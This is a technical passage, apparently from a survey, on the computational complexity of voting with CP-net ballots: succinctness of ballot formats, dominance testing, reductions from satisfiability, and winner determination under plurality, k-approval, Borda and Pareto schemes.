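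Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, compare three such formats. Full tables are the standard CP-net format. Conjunctive rules may mention only some of the parents, as in "if the first stop is not built, no bus line", and several rules may cover the same case. The third format allows any formula. Fargier and Mengin call one format strictly more succinct than another if translating into it never lengthens a ballot more than polynomially, but translating back sometimes does. They prove that formulas are strictly more succinct than conjunctive rules, and conjunctive rules than full tables.

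Suppose a town is voting on a bus line and its 19 stops. One voter has an unconditional preference on each stop, and wants the line only if the town builds all of them. A full table for the line has 2^19 rows. With conjunctive rules, the voter needs 20 statements for the line, one for the case where all the stops exist and one for each stop that might be missing.

In the second example, there are nine districts with two possible stops each, and the voter wants the line only if every district gets at least one stop. Conjunctive rules need 2^9 = 512 statements, one for each way of picking one stop per district, plus nine more, one for each district that might get no stop. A formula can express the condition directly.

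| Format | Statements, all 19 stops required | Statements, one stop per district required |
|---|---|---|
| Full tables | 524,307 | 262,162 |
| Conjunctive rules | 39 | 539 |
| Formulas | 21 | 20 |

The formulas are longer than single cp-statements, but each fits on a line or two. The in-degree no longer determines the length of the ballot. The first voter's net has an issue with 19 parents, so it is far from compact in Dorn and Krüger's sense, yet it is short. An algorithm that looks up every candidate again takes time exponential in the length of this ballot, because the ballot no longer contains a long table.

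Formulas shorten the tables of voters whose rules are easy to state, but not every table. An issue with 19 parents has 2^524,288 possible tables, and most have no short description, for the same reason that most rankings have none.

They also make some questions about the ballot harder. In a generalised CP-net, the rules for an issue might leave a case uncovered or contradict each other. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking for both faults, and so deciding whether the rules form a proper CP-net, is co-NP-complete. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula φ can never be true. Each variable of φ becomes an issue with an unconditional preference. One more issue, z, has a single rule, which says that the voter prefers yes if φ is false. This rule covers every case exactly when φ can never be true. If the voter had to submit a full table for z instead, a program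 could find any blank rows in time linear in the length of the table. With 30 variables, the table would have about a billion rows. Searching them counts as easy only when the table is the input, because running time is measured against the length of the input.

When Goldsmith and colleagues classify other problems about CP-nets, they follow the common convention of assuming that the input is a proper CP-net. Their classifications therefore don't include the work of checking this. An election office that accepted ballots written with formulas would have no guarantee that each one was a proper CP-net.

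Default rows avoid this problem. If a voter gives one formula for each yes/no issue, meaning "yes if the formula is true, otherwise no", the rules cover every case exactly once, so there is nothing to check. But it may still be hard to tell whether two ballots express the same preferences. Fargier and Mengin note that this takes polynomial time with full tables and prove that it is co-NP-hard with formulas, since it includes checking whether two formulas are logically equivalent.

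Questions about a single candidate stay easy to answer. A program can put the candidate's values into each formula to find the voter's preference. The forward sweep therefore still finds the favourite in an acyclic net, evaluating one or a few formulas per issue. Fargier and Mengin show that a program can also quickly check whether any statement on the ballot improves a given candidate, even in a more general language whose statements can change several issues at once.

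That language also lets a voter state that one issue matters more than others. For example, a single statement of importance can record that a voter wants the bus line whatever happens on 19 other issues. Fargier and Mengin show how to write the same preference without such statements, using statements that change several issues together. Each of these can leave any of the other issues alone, change it from yes to no, or change it from no to yes, which makes 3^19 statements, or about 1.2 billion. Ordinary cp-statements change one issue at a time and cannot record the preference.

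Results about compact CP-nets hold whether voters write their conditions as tables or as formulas. If no issue has more than three parents, for example, a full table has at most eight rows, so formulas can shorten the ballot only by a constant factor. When the number of parents can grow with the number of issues, a claim that a problem is "hard for CP-nets" is incomplete unless it specifies which format the voters use.

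## Deciding whether a voter prefers one candidate to another

With an explicit ranking, a program can compare two candidates by checking which comes first in the list, but with a CP-net it has to find out whether a chain of improving flips leads from one to the other. A majority contest between two candidates involves this test for every voter, so the difficulty carries over to group decisions.

Even with three issues, a wrong first step can lead the search to a dead end. The evening-dress voter prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white one if they don't. This voter prefers a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt to a white suit with a red shirt, because changing the jacket is an improvement, and so is changing the shirt afterwards. But changing the trousers to black also improves on the white suit, and a program that does this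 first can never return to white trousers, because the voter always prefers black ones. It has to go back and try the jacket. With many issues there can be an enormous number of such dead ends, and whether a program can avoid them depends largely on the graph of dependencies.

### Results by the shape of the graph

The table gives the known results for issues with two values.

| Dependencies between the issues | Difficulty of deciding dominance |
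|---|---|
| Tree: no issue has more than one parent | Polynomial |
| Polytree: no cycle even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, and a constant limit on parents | Polynomial |
| Acyclic, with polynomially many paths between any two issues | NP-complete |
| Acyclic, without further limits | NP-hard, not known to be in NP |
| Any graph, with conditions written as formulas | PSPACE-complete |

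For trees, Boutilier and colleagues give an algorithm that starts from the supposedly worse candidate and sets aside every issue that already has its target value and on which no remaining issue depends. It then looks for an issue whose value can improve while nothing below it in the tree can, and flips that issue. The algorithm repeats these steps until no issues remain or no such flip exists. The answer is yes in the first case and no in the second. The algorithm never backtracks, because nothing below a flipped issue could have changed until that flip took place.

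A chain can have many more flips than there are issues on which the two candidates differ. Suppose a voter prefers yes on issue 1, wants issues 2 and 3 each to match the issue before it, and wants issues 4 and 5 each to differ from the issue before it. The candidates no-yes-no-yes-no and yes-yes-yes-yes-yes differ on three issues, but the shortest chain from one to the other has nine flips. It changes issues 3, 4 and 5, then 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 2 and 3. In general, Boutilier and colleagues' example with 2k + 1 issues needs (k + 1)² flips, which is 441 for 41 issues. In a tree with m issues, m² flips are always enough. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a faster test for trees, which decides whether a chain exists in time proportional to m, without writing the chain out.

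The evening-dress graph is a polytree, because the jacket and the trousers both point to the shirt and nothing else connects them. Boutilier and colleagues use an algorithm from research on automated planning to show that dominance can still be decided in polynomial time on polytrees. If no issue has more than κ parents, the bound on the running time is 2^(2κ) × m^(2κ+3). With κ = 2 and 20 issues, this is about 20 billion steps, although there are only about a million candidates, so the bound is not very informative for nets of this size.

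In other acyclic nets, the number of paths between issues limits the length of the shortest chain. An issue only needs to flip to let one of its children flip or to reach its own final value, so it needs at most one more flip than its children need in total. Boutilier and colleagues apply this bound from the bottom of the graph upwards to show that an issue needs at most one more flip than the number of directed paths that leave it. If there are at most δ paths between any two issues, the shortest chain has at most δm² + m flips. When δ is polynomial in the size of the net, the chain is a short proof of a yes answer, so the problem is in NP.

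### Turning a logical formula into a ballot

A short chain can still be hard to find. Boutilier and colleagues proved this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Their nets had issues with up to six parents. Lukasiewicz and Malizia reduced this to three, and illustrate their method with the formula

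(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₄).

This becomes a ballot on 16 yes/no issues, which we can describe as follows:

- Each variable has two variable issues, "xᵢ true" and "xᵢ false". The voter always prefers yes on both.
- Each of the six literals has a literal issue. For the literal xᵢ, the voter prefers yes if "xᵢ true" is yes and "xᵢ false" is no, and otherwise prefers no. For the literal "not xᵢ", the voter prefers yes if "xᵢ false" is yes and "xᵢ true" is no, and otherwise prefers no.
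- Each clause has a clause issue. The voter prefers yes if at least one of the clause's three literal issues is yes, and otherwise prefers no.

The starting candidate has the value "no" on all 16 issues. The target has "yes" on the variable and clause issues and "no" on the literal issues. The voter prefers the target to the starting candidate exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true.

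Setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false satisfies both clauses. The chain first changes "x₁ true" and "x₂ false" to yes. The voter then prefers yes on the literal issue for x₁ in the first clause and on the one for "not x₂" in the second, so the chain changes both to yes. This allows it to change both clause issues to yes. The chain then changes the other six variable issues to yes. Every variable now has yes on both of its issues, so the voter prefers no on every literal issue, and the chain changes the two literal issues back to no. The clause issues stay at yes because a chain need not use every available flip. The chain reaches the target after 14 flips.

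Conversely, if a chain reaches the target, the formula is satisfiable, because each variable issue can change only once. If "x₁ true" changes to yes before "x₁ false" does, then "x₁ false" is never yes while "x₁ true" is no, so the issue for the literal x₁ can change to yes but the issue for "not x₁" never can. The order of the two flips therefore fixes one truth value for x₁ along the whole chain. A chain that reaches the target also changes every clause issue to yes, and each of these flips needs a literal issue that is yes at that moment. The truth values fixed by the chain therefore make every clause true.

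The comparison is hard even when the preference tables are short. A variable issue needs one cp-statement, a literal issue four and a clause issue eight, so the whole ballot has 48 statements. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives 2v + 20c statements, so the ballot grows linearly with the formula. A small change reduces the maximum number of parents from three to two. Each clause gets an extra issue, on which the voter prefers yes if the first or second literal issue is yes. The clause issue then depends only on this new issue and the third literal issue. The new issue has the value no in the target and, like the literal issues, can return to it at the end. Since one parent per issue gives a tree, the difficulty for two-valued acyclic nets starts at two parents.

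Dominance is hard to decide relative to the length of the ballot, which is a short encoding of a much larger graph. The 16 issues produce 65,536 candidates, joined by 524,288 arrows that each change one issue. If the input were this whole graph, a program could search for a path between two candidates in time proportional to the graph's size. But the ballot fits on a page or two, and no known method is fast on all such ballots.

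### How long a chain can get

The argument that chains are short fails when an acyclic net has too many paths. If there are 40 issues and each depends on the two before it, the net is compact, with 155 statements, but 102,334,155 paths lead from the first issue to the last. The bound on the number of flips is then too large to be useful, although the shortest chains may still be short.

Boutilier and colleagues left open whether dominance in all two-valued acyclic nets is in NP. Lukasiewicz and Malizia still listed the question as open in 2018, and no later result appears to have settled it. The problem is in PSPACE.

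Experiments suggest that chains are usually short. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) were concerned that earlier researchers had generated their test nets in ad hoc ways that could bias the results. In *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, they devised a polynomial-time method that draws a net uniformly at random from all those with a given number of issues and a given limit on parents. They found that the longest chain needed in small two-valued nets with m issues has (m + 1)²/4 flips, rounded down. This is nine flips for five issues, as in the tree example, and would be 420 for 40 issues.

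Proving this formula for all two-valued acyclic nets would show that dominance is in NP, but the formula may fail for larger nets. Boutilier and colleagues cite a result by Domshlak that chains may have to be exponentially long in m if the number of parents is unlimited. Even that would not settle whether dominance is in NP when tables are written out in full. A chain never visits a candidate twice, so it has fewer than 2^m flips, about twice the length of a table with m − 1 parents. The uncertainty remains for nets with many paths and short tables.

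Chains can be much longer when issues have more than two values. Boutilier and colleagues construct a net of three-valued issues, each with at most one parent, in which the voter leaves some pairs of values unranked. With 21 issues the shortest chain has more than 4,000 flips, and the length roughly doubles with every two issues added. A chain is then no longer a short proof of the voter's preference, even though the graph is as simple as in the easiest two-valued case.

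### Cyclic nets

Goldsmith and colleagues proved that dominance is PSPACE-complete if the graph may contain cycles. They reduced from STRIPS planning, a standard problem in artificial intelligence. A STRIPS problem has true/false variables, a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change some of the variables. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a series of actions leads from start to goal is PSPACE-complete. A flip works like an action whose conditions are the parents' values and whose effect is a change to one issue. Boutilier and colleagues had already used this similarity for the opposite reduction, from dominance to planning.

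Because a flip changes only one issue and an action can change several variables, Goldsmith and colleagues split each action into a series of single changes. They added a marker variable that blocks all other actions until the series is complete. Each single change becomes a cp-statement, so the goal dominates the starting state exactly when a plan exists.

These statements leave many cases uncovered, so they do not form a proper CP-net. To fill the gaps, Goldsmith and colleagues gave each issue x a twin y, and the voter always wants x to equal y. If all the other pairs match and an original statement about x applies, the voter's preference on y follows that statement. Otherwise, the voter wants y to equal x. Each flip of x in the original net now takes two flips, first of y and then of x, and no other issue can change in between.

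Each twin depends on every other issue. Ten original issues become 20 in the new net, so a full table for one twin would have 2^19 = 524,288 rows. Goldsmith and colleagues avoid this by writing the conditions as formulas, so their proof does not cover cyclic nets given as full tables.

The result holds even when a ballot is free of contradictions, meaning that some ranking satisfies its net, as with the townspeople who want exactly one of the pool and the court. Checking whether a cyclic net is free of contradictions is itself PSPACE-complete.

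### Incomparable candidates and the best candidate

A single chain in either direction shows that two candidates are comparable, but showing that they are incomparable requires ruling out every chain in both directions. For acyclic nets with polynomially many paths, deciding incomparability is in co-NP, because any two comparable candidates have a short chain between them that proves it.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia use the same formula ballot to show that deciding whether two candidates are incomparable is co-NP-complete. The variable issues cannot return to no, so no chain leads from the target back to the starting candidate. The two candidates are therefore incomparable exactly when no choice of truth values satisfies the formula. If the CP-net can contain cycles, deciding incomparability is PSPACE-complete, like deciding dominance.

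Checking whether a given candidate is the best one in an acyclic net is much easier. Every candidate except the best one has at least one improving flip, so a program only has to look up one row per issue and check that no flip improves the given candidate. On the formula ballot this takes 16 lookups. Lukasiewicz and Malizia show that the check needs only logarithmic memory, enough for a few counters that mark positions in the ballot.

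Computing the best candidate takes a forward sweep, which is also fast but harder to divide among many processors. *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* (Malizia, 2018) turns a logic circuit into a CP-net with one issue per gate and at most two parents per issue. The voter prefers yes on an issue exactly when the gate would output "true", given the values of its inputs. The best candidate then lists the output of every gate, so finding it evaluates the circuit. Evaluating a circuit is one of the hardest problems in P, and computer scientists believe such problems gain little from parallel processing.

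A program can also put two candidates in an order that the ballot allows, without finding out whether the ballot requires that order. Boutilier and colleagues look for an issue on which the candidates differ while agreeing on all its ancestors. At least one ranking that satisfies the net puts the candidate with the better value on that issue first. In the dinner example, candidates 4 and 5 differ on the main course, which has no parents, so a program can put the meat dinner first. This test does not show that the opposite order is also allowed. The method puts any K candidates in a consistent order in about m × K² steps. Such an order is enough for listing a shop's products sensibly, but not for a vote count that must credit voters only with preferences they have stated.

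### Tests on random nets

Practical methods usually start from the candidate thought to be worse and follow improving flips until they reach the other candidate, the target, or run out of flips. They save time by pruning unnecessary branches. Suffix fixing, a method from Boutilier and colleagues, lists the issues with parents before children and never changes the issues at the end of the list once they match the target. Penalty pruning, by Li and colleagues, gives each candidate a score that falls with every improving flip. It drops a candidate if the gap between its score and the target's is smaller than the number of issues on which the two differ.

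Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017), in *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, give each candidate a number, its rank, that rises with every improving flip. They also compute the smallest rise that flipping each issue can produce. If a candidate's rank plus the smallest rises for the issues on which it still differs from the target exceeds the target's rank, no chain of improving flips can lead from that candidate to the target.

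In their example, a passenger on a long-haul flight in term time prefers first class to economy and economy to business. The passenger wants to pay for Wi-Fi in first and business class, but not in economy. The program checks whether the passenger prefers first class without Wi-Fi to business class with it. It starts from business class with Wi-Fi and searches for a series of improving flips to the target, which has rank 121 in units of 1/24. Moving to first class with Wi-Fi gives a rank of 122, which exceeds the target, so the program discards that branch. Moving to economy with Wi-Fi gives 117, and the two remaining differences add at least 4, so the target is still within reach. The program then drops the Wi-Fi and moves to first class, reaching the target in three flips, so the passenger does prefer first class without Wi-Fi.

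For each size of net, Laing and colleagues generated 100 random nets and asked ten random questions about each. Their two-valued nets had three to ten issues, and their nets with up to five values per issue had three to eight. They tested suffix fixing, penalty pruning and rank pruning, alone and in every combination, and measured how many candidates each method added to its search and how long it took. Rank pruning was the best single method by a wide margin on both measures, and its search size and running time also grew more slowly with the number of issues. For two-valued nets, rank pruning with suffix fixing was the fastest combination on average, but it was not significantly faster than rank pruning alone. Adding penalty pruning to rank pruning made the program slower, because the extra checks took longer than the search they saved. The paper plots average times instead of listing them,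 so it is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating times in seconds.

Researchers have continued to work on faster tests. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes an algorithm for acyclic nets that splits a dominance question into questions about smaller nets, and can answer no to some of them after a single check. In *Conditional preference networks*, Laing (2020) still named the amount of computation dominance tests need as one of two problems that make CP-nets difficult to use in practice.

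Laing and colleagues tested small nets. Ten two-valued issues produce only 1,024 candidates, so even a search without pruning ends quickly. Ten issues are also just enough to encode a formula with one clause on three different variables, and such a formula is always satisfiable. The experiments show which pruning method saves the most work on typical small ballots, but they do not test the ballots that make dominance NP-hard.

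## Finding the winner when each CP-net is completed to a full ranking

A dominance test is hard because a CP-net does not rank some pairs of candidates. Turning each net into one full ranking avoids the test and makes it possible to apply a one-step voting rule such as plurality or k-approval. A program does not need to write out the full ranking, because the usual method lets it read any part directly from the net.

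### Ranking candidates by counting in binary

In the method Dorn and Krüger describe, each voter puts the issues in order of importance, with parents before children. A program then writes each candidate as a string of m binary digits, one per issue in that order. A digit is 0 if the issue has the value the voter prefers, given the values of its parents, and 1 otherwise. Read as binary numbers, the strings rank the candidates from 00…0, the best, to 11…1, the worst.

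In the dinner net, with the order main course, soup, wine, the binary numbers 000 to 111 stand for candidates 1 to 8. Candidate 4, a meat main with vegetable soup and white wine, is 011 because only its main course is the preferred option. To find the next-best candidate, the program adds one to get 100 and decodes it from left to right. The less preferred main course is fish, the preferred soup with fish is vegetable, and the preferred wine with vegetable soup is red, which gives candidate 5. The net leaves these two candidates incomparable, but the completion ranks candidate 4 higher because the main course comes first in the order.

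The completed ranking always satisfies the net. An improving flip turns one digit from 1 to 0 and leaves earlier digits unchanged, since an issue's children come later in the order. Later digits may turn from 0 to 1, but together they are worth less than the digit that turned to 0, so the number falls.

Brafman, Pilotto and colleagues (2011), in *The Next Best Solution*, proved that, given any candidate, finding the next-best one takes polynomial time for acyclic nets. They needed this for matching problems, such as assigning doctors to hospitals, in which one side goes down a list of preferred partners that may be too long to write out. With ten issues, which give about a thousand possible partners on each side, their program took less than a second when it computed each next-best partner only as needed. It was slower when it wrote out the lists in advance.

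A program can also find the candidate in any place r directly, by writing r − 1 in binary and decoding the digits. Reversing these steps gives a candidate's place. Lang and colleagues show that both tasks take time proportional to m on lexicographic preference trees, which rank candidates in the same way. With 40 issues, a program can find the candidate in place 500 billion with about 40 table lookups.

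Not every completion makes this step easy. *Finding the Next Solution in Constraint- and Preference-Based Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Brafman, Rossi and colleagues, 2010) studies the same step for problems whose solutions must meet a set of constraints. When the constraints form a tree, finding the next solution is easy in a lexicographic order that follows the tree, but NP-hard in an order that ranks solutions by the sum of their values, even though that order is just as easy to describe.

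Comparing two candidates is now easy, but the completed ranking can include preferences that the net does not imply. For example, in the 16-issue ballot built from a logical formula, the net implies that the voter prefers the target to the starting candidate exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Every order of importance must begin with one of the variable issues, because all the others have parents. The target has the preferred value on that issue and the starting candidate does not, so the completion ranks the target higher whether or not the formula is satisfiable. This hides the hardness of the original comparison, because the program no longer has to work out what the voter has stated.

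### Plurality, veto and short lists of approved candidates

Plurality depends only on each voter's best candidate, and veto depends only on each voter's worst. In an acyclic CP-net, the best and worst candidates are the same in every completion, so the order of importance doesn't affect the winner under either rule.

To find the plurality winner, a program runs one forward sweep per voter to identify each voter's favourite, then counts the favourites. With 100 voters and 40 issues, this takes 4,000 lookups and a tally of at most 100 candidates. The winner problem for plurality was co-NP-complete when the ballots were logical formulas, but a voter with an acyclic CP-net gives the point to a single candidate that is easy to find.

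*Bribery in Voting Over Combinatorial Domains Is Easy* (Mattei, Pini and colleagues, 2012) does the same for veto with the reversed nets. Since n voters veto at most n candidates, all the others tie for first place whenever there are more candidates than voters. The winners are easy to compute, but with ten issues and 20 voters, at least 1,004 of the 1,024 candidates win.

Under k-approval with a small k, the program lists each voter's top k candidates by counting up from zero. Only these candidates, at most k × n of them, have any points. Dorn, Krüger and Scharpfenecker (2015) point out in *Often harder than in the Constructive Case* that this takes polynomial time as long as k is polynomial in n and m. With 40 issues, 100 voters and k = 50, the program counts points for at most 5,000 of the 1.1 trillion candidates. Endriss notes that a small k has much the same weakness as plurality, since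 the approvals may be spread too thinly to single out a winner.

### Blocks of approved candidates

With a larger k, the ballots contain more information, but the lists become too long to write out. They can still have a short description. When k = 2^j, a voter's top k candidates are those whose numbers begin with m − j zeros, followed by any j digits. The voter therefore approves every candidate that has the voter's preferred values on the m − j most important issues, whatever its values on the rest. With k = 2, the dinner voter approves meat and fish soup with either wine.

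If all voters share one order of importance, the blocks of any two voters are either identical or have no candidate in common. Mattei and colleagues can therefore treat each block as a single bundle. The election becomes a plurality vote on the first m − j issues, and the last j issues don't affect the result. Listing all 2^j winners could take exponential space, so Dorn and colleagues report the winning block with the last j issues marked "don't care".

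With a shared order, the same idea works for every other k. If there are eight candidates and k = 7, the numbers from 000 to 110 split into three blocks, which are those that begin with 0, those that begin with 10, and 110 itself. In general, a ballot splits into one block for each 1 in the binary form of k, so it has at most m blocks. Any two blocks, even from different voters, are either nested or disjoint. The blocks that contain a given winner are nested, so any candidate in the smallest of them scores at least as many points as that winner. The program can therefore find a winner by testing one candidate from each block, which means at most n × m candidates.

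Requiring a shared order excludes some elections, such as those where one voter's preferred soup depends on the wine and another's preferred wine depends on the soup. When several orders are possible, the choice of order can change the result. Suppose three voters with unconditional preferences decide on the pool and the court, and one wants both, one wants neither, and one wants only the pool. Under 2-approval, each voter approves the two candidates that match their preference on the more important issue. If the pool comes first for everyone, "both" and "pool only" tie for the win. If the court comes first, "neither" and "pool only" tie.

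### Turning a formula into an election

When voters have different orders of importance, their blocks can overlap without being nested. Dorn and colleagues prove that finding a k-approval winner is then NP-hard for general k. They reduce from 3-SAT, with one issue for each variable and one voter for each clause, and set k = 7 × 2^(m−3), seven eighths of all candidates.

Each voter's three most important issues are the variables in their clause, and on each of them the voter prefers the value that makes the literal true. The preferences on the other issues do not matter. Of the eight ways to set the three issues, only the one with the wrong value on all three makes the clause false. Candidates with this setting have numbers that begin with 111, so they fill the last eighth of the ranking. (A clause has only one failing combination, not two as Dorn and colleagues write, and their value of k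 fits one.) The voter therefore approves exactly the candidates that make the clause true. A candidate approved by every voter exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a program that can find a winner can decide satisfiability by counting the winner's points.

The formula from the dominance proof, (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₄), gives an election with four issues, 16 candidates and k = 14:

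| Voter | Order of importance | Preferred values, in that order | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clause | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes, yes, no, either | no on 1 and 2, yes on 3 |
| Second clause | 2, 3, 4, 1 | no, yes, no, either | yes on 2 and 4, no on 3 |

Each voter rejects two candidates, and the two voters have no rejected candidate in common. The other 12 candidates have two points each, and they are the 12 assignments that make the formula true.

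These voters' nets have no arrows, so each consists of m unconditional cp-statements, and the voter's favourite is easy to read from them. The dominance proof needed issues with at least two parents, and here no issue has any. The problem is hard because short ballots approve exponentially many candidates. With 40 issues, a ballot of 40 statements and an order of importance approves about 962 billion candidates, and finding a winner means finding a candidate that as many ballots as possible approve.

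With explicit rankings, a program can find the k-approval winner by reading the first k entries of each ballot and adding up the points. The hardness of k-approval on completed CP-nets therefore comes from the compact encoding.

Each voter in this election approves seven eighths of the candidates, so the average candidate is approved by seven eighths of the voters. With 100 voters, some candidate must have at least 88 points. A program can find such a candidate by fixing the issues one at a time, each time choosing the value that leaves the higher average score among the remaining candidates. This average is easy to compute because each ballot depends on only three issues. But unless P = NP, no program can quickly tell in every case whether some candidate has all 100 points.

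### A half, a quarter and other fractions

It would be odd for everyone to approve seven eighths of the candidates, but the problem is hard for other fractions too. Lang and colleagues had already proved a more general result in 2012 for voters who each have their own order of importance, even if all their preferences are unconditional. When each voter approves a quarter of the candidates, or any multiple of an eighth except a half and the whole, it is NP-hard to decide whether some candidate scores more than a given number of points. The same holds for sixteenths and smaller fixed fractions.

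When k is a quarter of the 2^m candidates, a voter approves those with the right values on the two most important issues. Lang and colleagues reduce from the problem of choosing truth values that make as few two-literal clauses true as possible. For the clause "x₃ or not x₄", they add a voter who cares most about issues 3 and 4 and wants no on 3 and yes on 4. This voter approves exactly the candidates that make the clause false, so the candidate with the most points makes the fewest clauses true. Since k is a power of two, the bundle method fails here only because the voters do not share an order of issues.

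When k is half the number of candidates, finding the winner is easy again, even if voters order the issues differently. Each voter approves the candidates with their preferred value on their most important issue, which amounts to one vote for that value. A winner has the value with more votes on each issue, and either value if the votes tie. Voters need to report only one issue and one value, but the rule ignores the rest of their nets.

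For the hard fractions, Lang and colleagues suggest using a MAXSAT solver, a program that takes a list of formulas and looks for truth values that satisfy as many of them as possible. Each ballot becomes one formula that is true for exactly the candidates the voter approves. If the dinner voter approves the top five candidates, for example, the formula is "the main course is right, or the soup and the wine are both right". The formulas have polynomial length for every k, and the winners are exactly the assignments that satisfy the most formulas. The problem remains NP-hard, but MAXSAT solvers often do well on practical inputs, though Lang and colleagues had not yet tested them on elections. *Aggregating conditionally lexicographic preferences using answer set programming solvers* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2013) applies another kind of logic-based solver to votes of this type.

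### Borda and majority contests

Lang earlier objected that the Borda count requires counting through an enormous set. The binary numbers make this counting unnecessary, because a candidate's number equals the number of candidates ranked above it. Its Borda score from that voter is therefore 2^m − 1 minus its number. In the dinner net, candidate 4 has the number 3 and scores 7 − 3 = 4 points.

The score also splits into a sum over the issues. A voter gives a candidate 2^(m−1) points for having the value the voter prefers on the most important issue, half as many for the next issue, and so on down to one point. If no voter has conditional preferences, the program can choose the best value for each issue separately, even if voters rank the issues differently. However, the weights fall so steeply that one voter who ranks an issue first can offset 16,384 voters who rank it 15th.

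Finding the Borda winner is NP-hard when voters have conditional preferences, even if they all rank the issues in the same order of importance. Choosing the value that earns the most points on one issue may reduce the points earned on the issues that depend on it, so an algorithm cannot choose the values one at a time.

Lang and colleagues prove that Borda is also NP-hard on trees whose order of importance varies from branch to branch, even when the preferences are unconditional. The reduction is again from 3-SAT and uses one voter per clause and two extra issues. These issues swap places in each voter's order of importance depending on whether that voter's clause is true, which changes how many points each issue is worth.

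| Rule | Preferences | One shared order | Each voter's own order | Order varies within a ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-approval, k = half | any | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| k-approval, k = a quarter | any | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda | unconditional | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Borda | conditional | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Checking a Condorcet winner | any | polynomial | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |

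The last row concerns majority contests between completed rankings. With an odd number of voters and a shared order, a Condorcet winner always exists, and a program can find it by taking a majority vote on each issue in turn. With different orders, there may be none, even for three voters with unconditional preferences:

- Voter 1 wants both facilities and cares more about the pool: both, pool only, court only, neither.
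- Voter 2 wants only the court and cares more about the court: court only, both, neither, pool only.
- Voter 3 wants neither and cares more about the court: neither, pool only, court only, both.

"Court only" beats "both", "both" beats "pool only", and "pool only" beats "court only", each by two votes to one. "Neither" loses to "both" and to "court only". There is therefore no Condorcet winner. If everyone cared more about the pool, "court only" would be the Condorcet winner with the same three nets.

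A program can easily compare any two candidates in completed rankings, so the co-NP-hardness comes from the number of possible rivals. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate that wins the most majority contests, is even harder to apply. Lang and colleagues prove that computing a single candidate's Copeland score is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

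### When some candidates are not allowed

Often a group cannot choose every combination, for example because of a budget. Suppose every member of a library committee would like to have all the books on a list. The members agree that the best candidate is to buy every book, but if the budget covers only some of them, the result depends on which books matter most to whom.

If each member has a fixed order of importance, the Borda winner is still easy to find. A book receives 2^(m−1) points from each member who puts it first, half as many from each member who puts it second, and so on, and the committee buys the books with the most points. But under k-approval with k equal to a quarter of the number of possible selections, a member approves a selection if it contains their two most important books. If we draw each book as a point and each member as a line between their two most important books,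 the committee has to choose the points with the most lines among them. This is NP-hard when the number of books to buy is part of the input, since it includes deciding whether a graph contains a given number of points that are all linked to one another.

Constraints can even make it hard to find one voter's next-best candidate, because the next candidate in the ranking may be forbidden and the next allowed one may be much further down. For example, suppose a voter's order of issues starts with two new issues, X and Y, followed by the issues in a list of clauses φ. The voter prefers no on every issue, and a candidate is allowed only if it satisfies every clause of φ after "or X or not Y" is added to each. Every candidate with no on both X and Y is then allowed, and the last of these in the ranking has yes on all the other issues.

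The candidates with no on X and yes on Y come next in the ranking, but the rules allow them only if they satisfy φ. If none does, the next allowed candidate has yes on X and no on everything else. A single search for the next-best candidate therefore shows whether φ is satisfiable. Brafman and colleagues used this construction to prove that finding the next-best candidate is NP-hard for constraints in general, and extended the result to CP-nets with constraints. The problem remains polynomial if the net is acyclic, the constraints form a tree, and the tree's links create no cycle when combined with the net's arrows.

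## Finding the winner by pairwise comparison of candidates

Completing a CP-net ranks some pairs of candidates that the voter's cp-statements leave unordered. In *mCP nets*, Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004) instead leave those pairs unordered and count only the preferences that follow from the statements. An mCP-net is a collection of m CP-nets, one per voter. To compare two candidates, a program searches each voter's CP-net for a chain of improving flips from one to the other. This shows whether the voter prefers the first candidate, prefers the second, or finds the two incomparable. A voting scheme then combines these responses into a group result.

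Rossi and colleagues let voters leave some issues unranked because they had in mind a dinner party where Bob's choice between cheese and dessert depends on what Alice is having. The complexity results below assume that every voter ranks every issue, every net is acyclic, and every issue has two values.

### Optimal and optimum candidates

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if every voter prefers it, and majority-dominates another if more than half of all voters prefer it. Voters who find the two incomparable still count towards the total, so they make a majority harder to reach. When there are many independent issues, most pairs of candidates are incomparable on each ballot, so few pairs produce a majority.

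Under either scheme, a candidate is optimal if no rival dominates it, and optimum if it dominates every rival. There can be many optimal candidates but at most one optimum. The majority optimum extends the Condorcet winner to ballots that don't rank every pair of candidates.

In an example from Lukasiewicz and Malizia, three diners choose a main course and a wine:

- Alice prefers meat to fish, and wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Her order is meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, fish with red.
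- Bob prefers white wine to red, and wants fish with white wine and meat with red. His order is fish with white, meat with white, meat with red, fish with red.
- Chuck likes meat with red best. The rest of Chuck's net does not affect the results.

Alice, Bob and Chuck all prefer meat with red to fish with red, so fish with red is not Pareto optimal, but the other three dinners are. There is no Pareto optimum, because Alice and Bob have different favourites. Meat with red is the optimum under majority voting, because Alice and Chuck prefer it to every other dinner.

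### Pareto voting

To prove that one candidate Pareto-dominates another, it is enough to give a chain of improving flips for each voter. Deciding Pareto dominance is therefore in NP when these chains are short, which holds if there are only polynomially many paths between any two issues. All the results below for classes above P assume this condition. The problem is NP-hard because with a single voter it is the ordinary dominance test.

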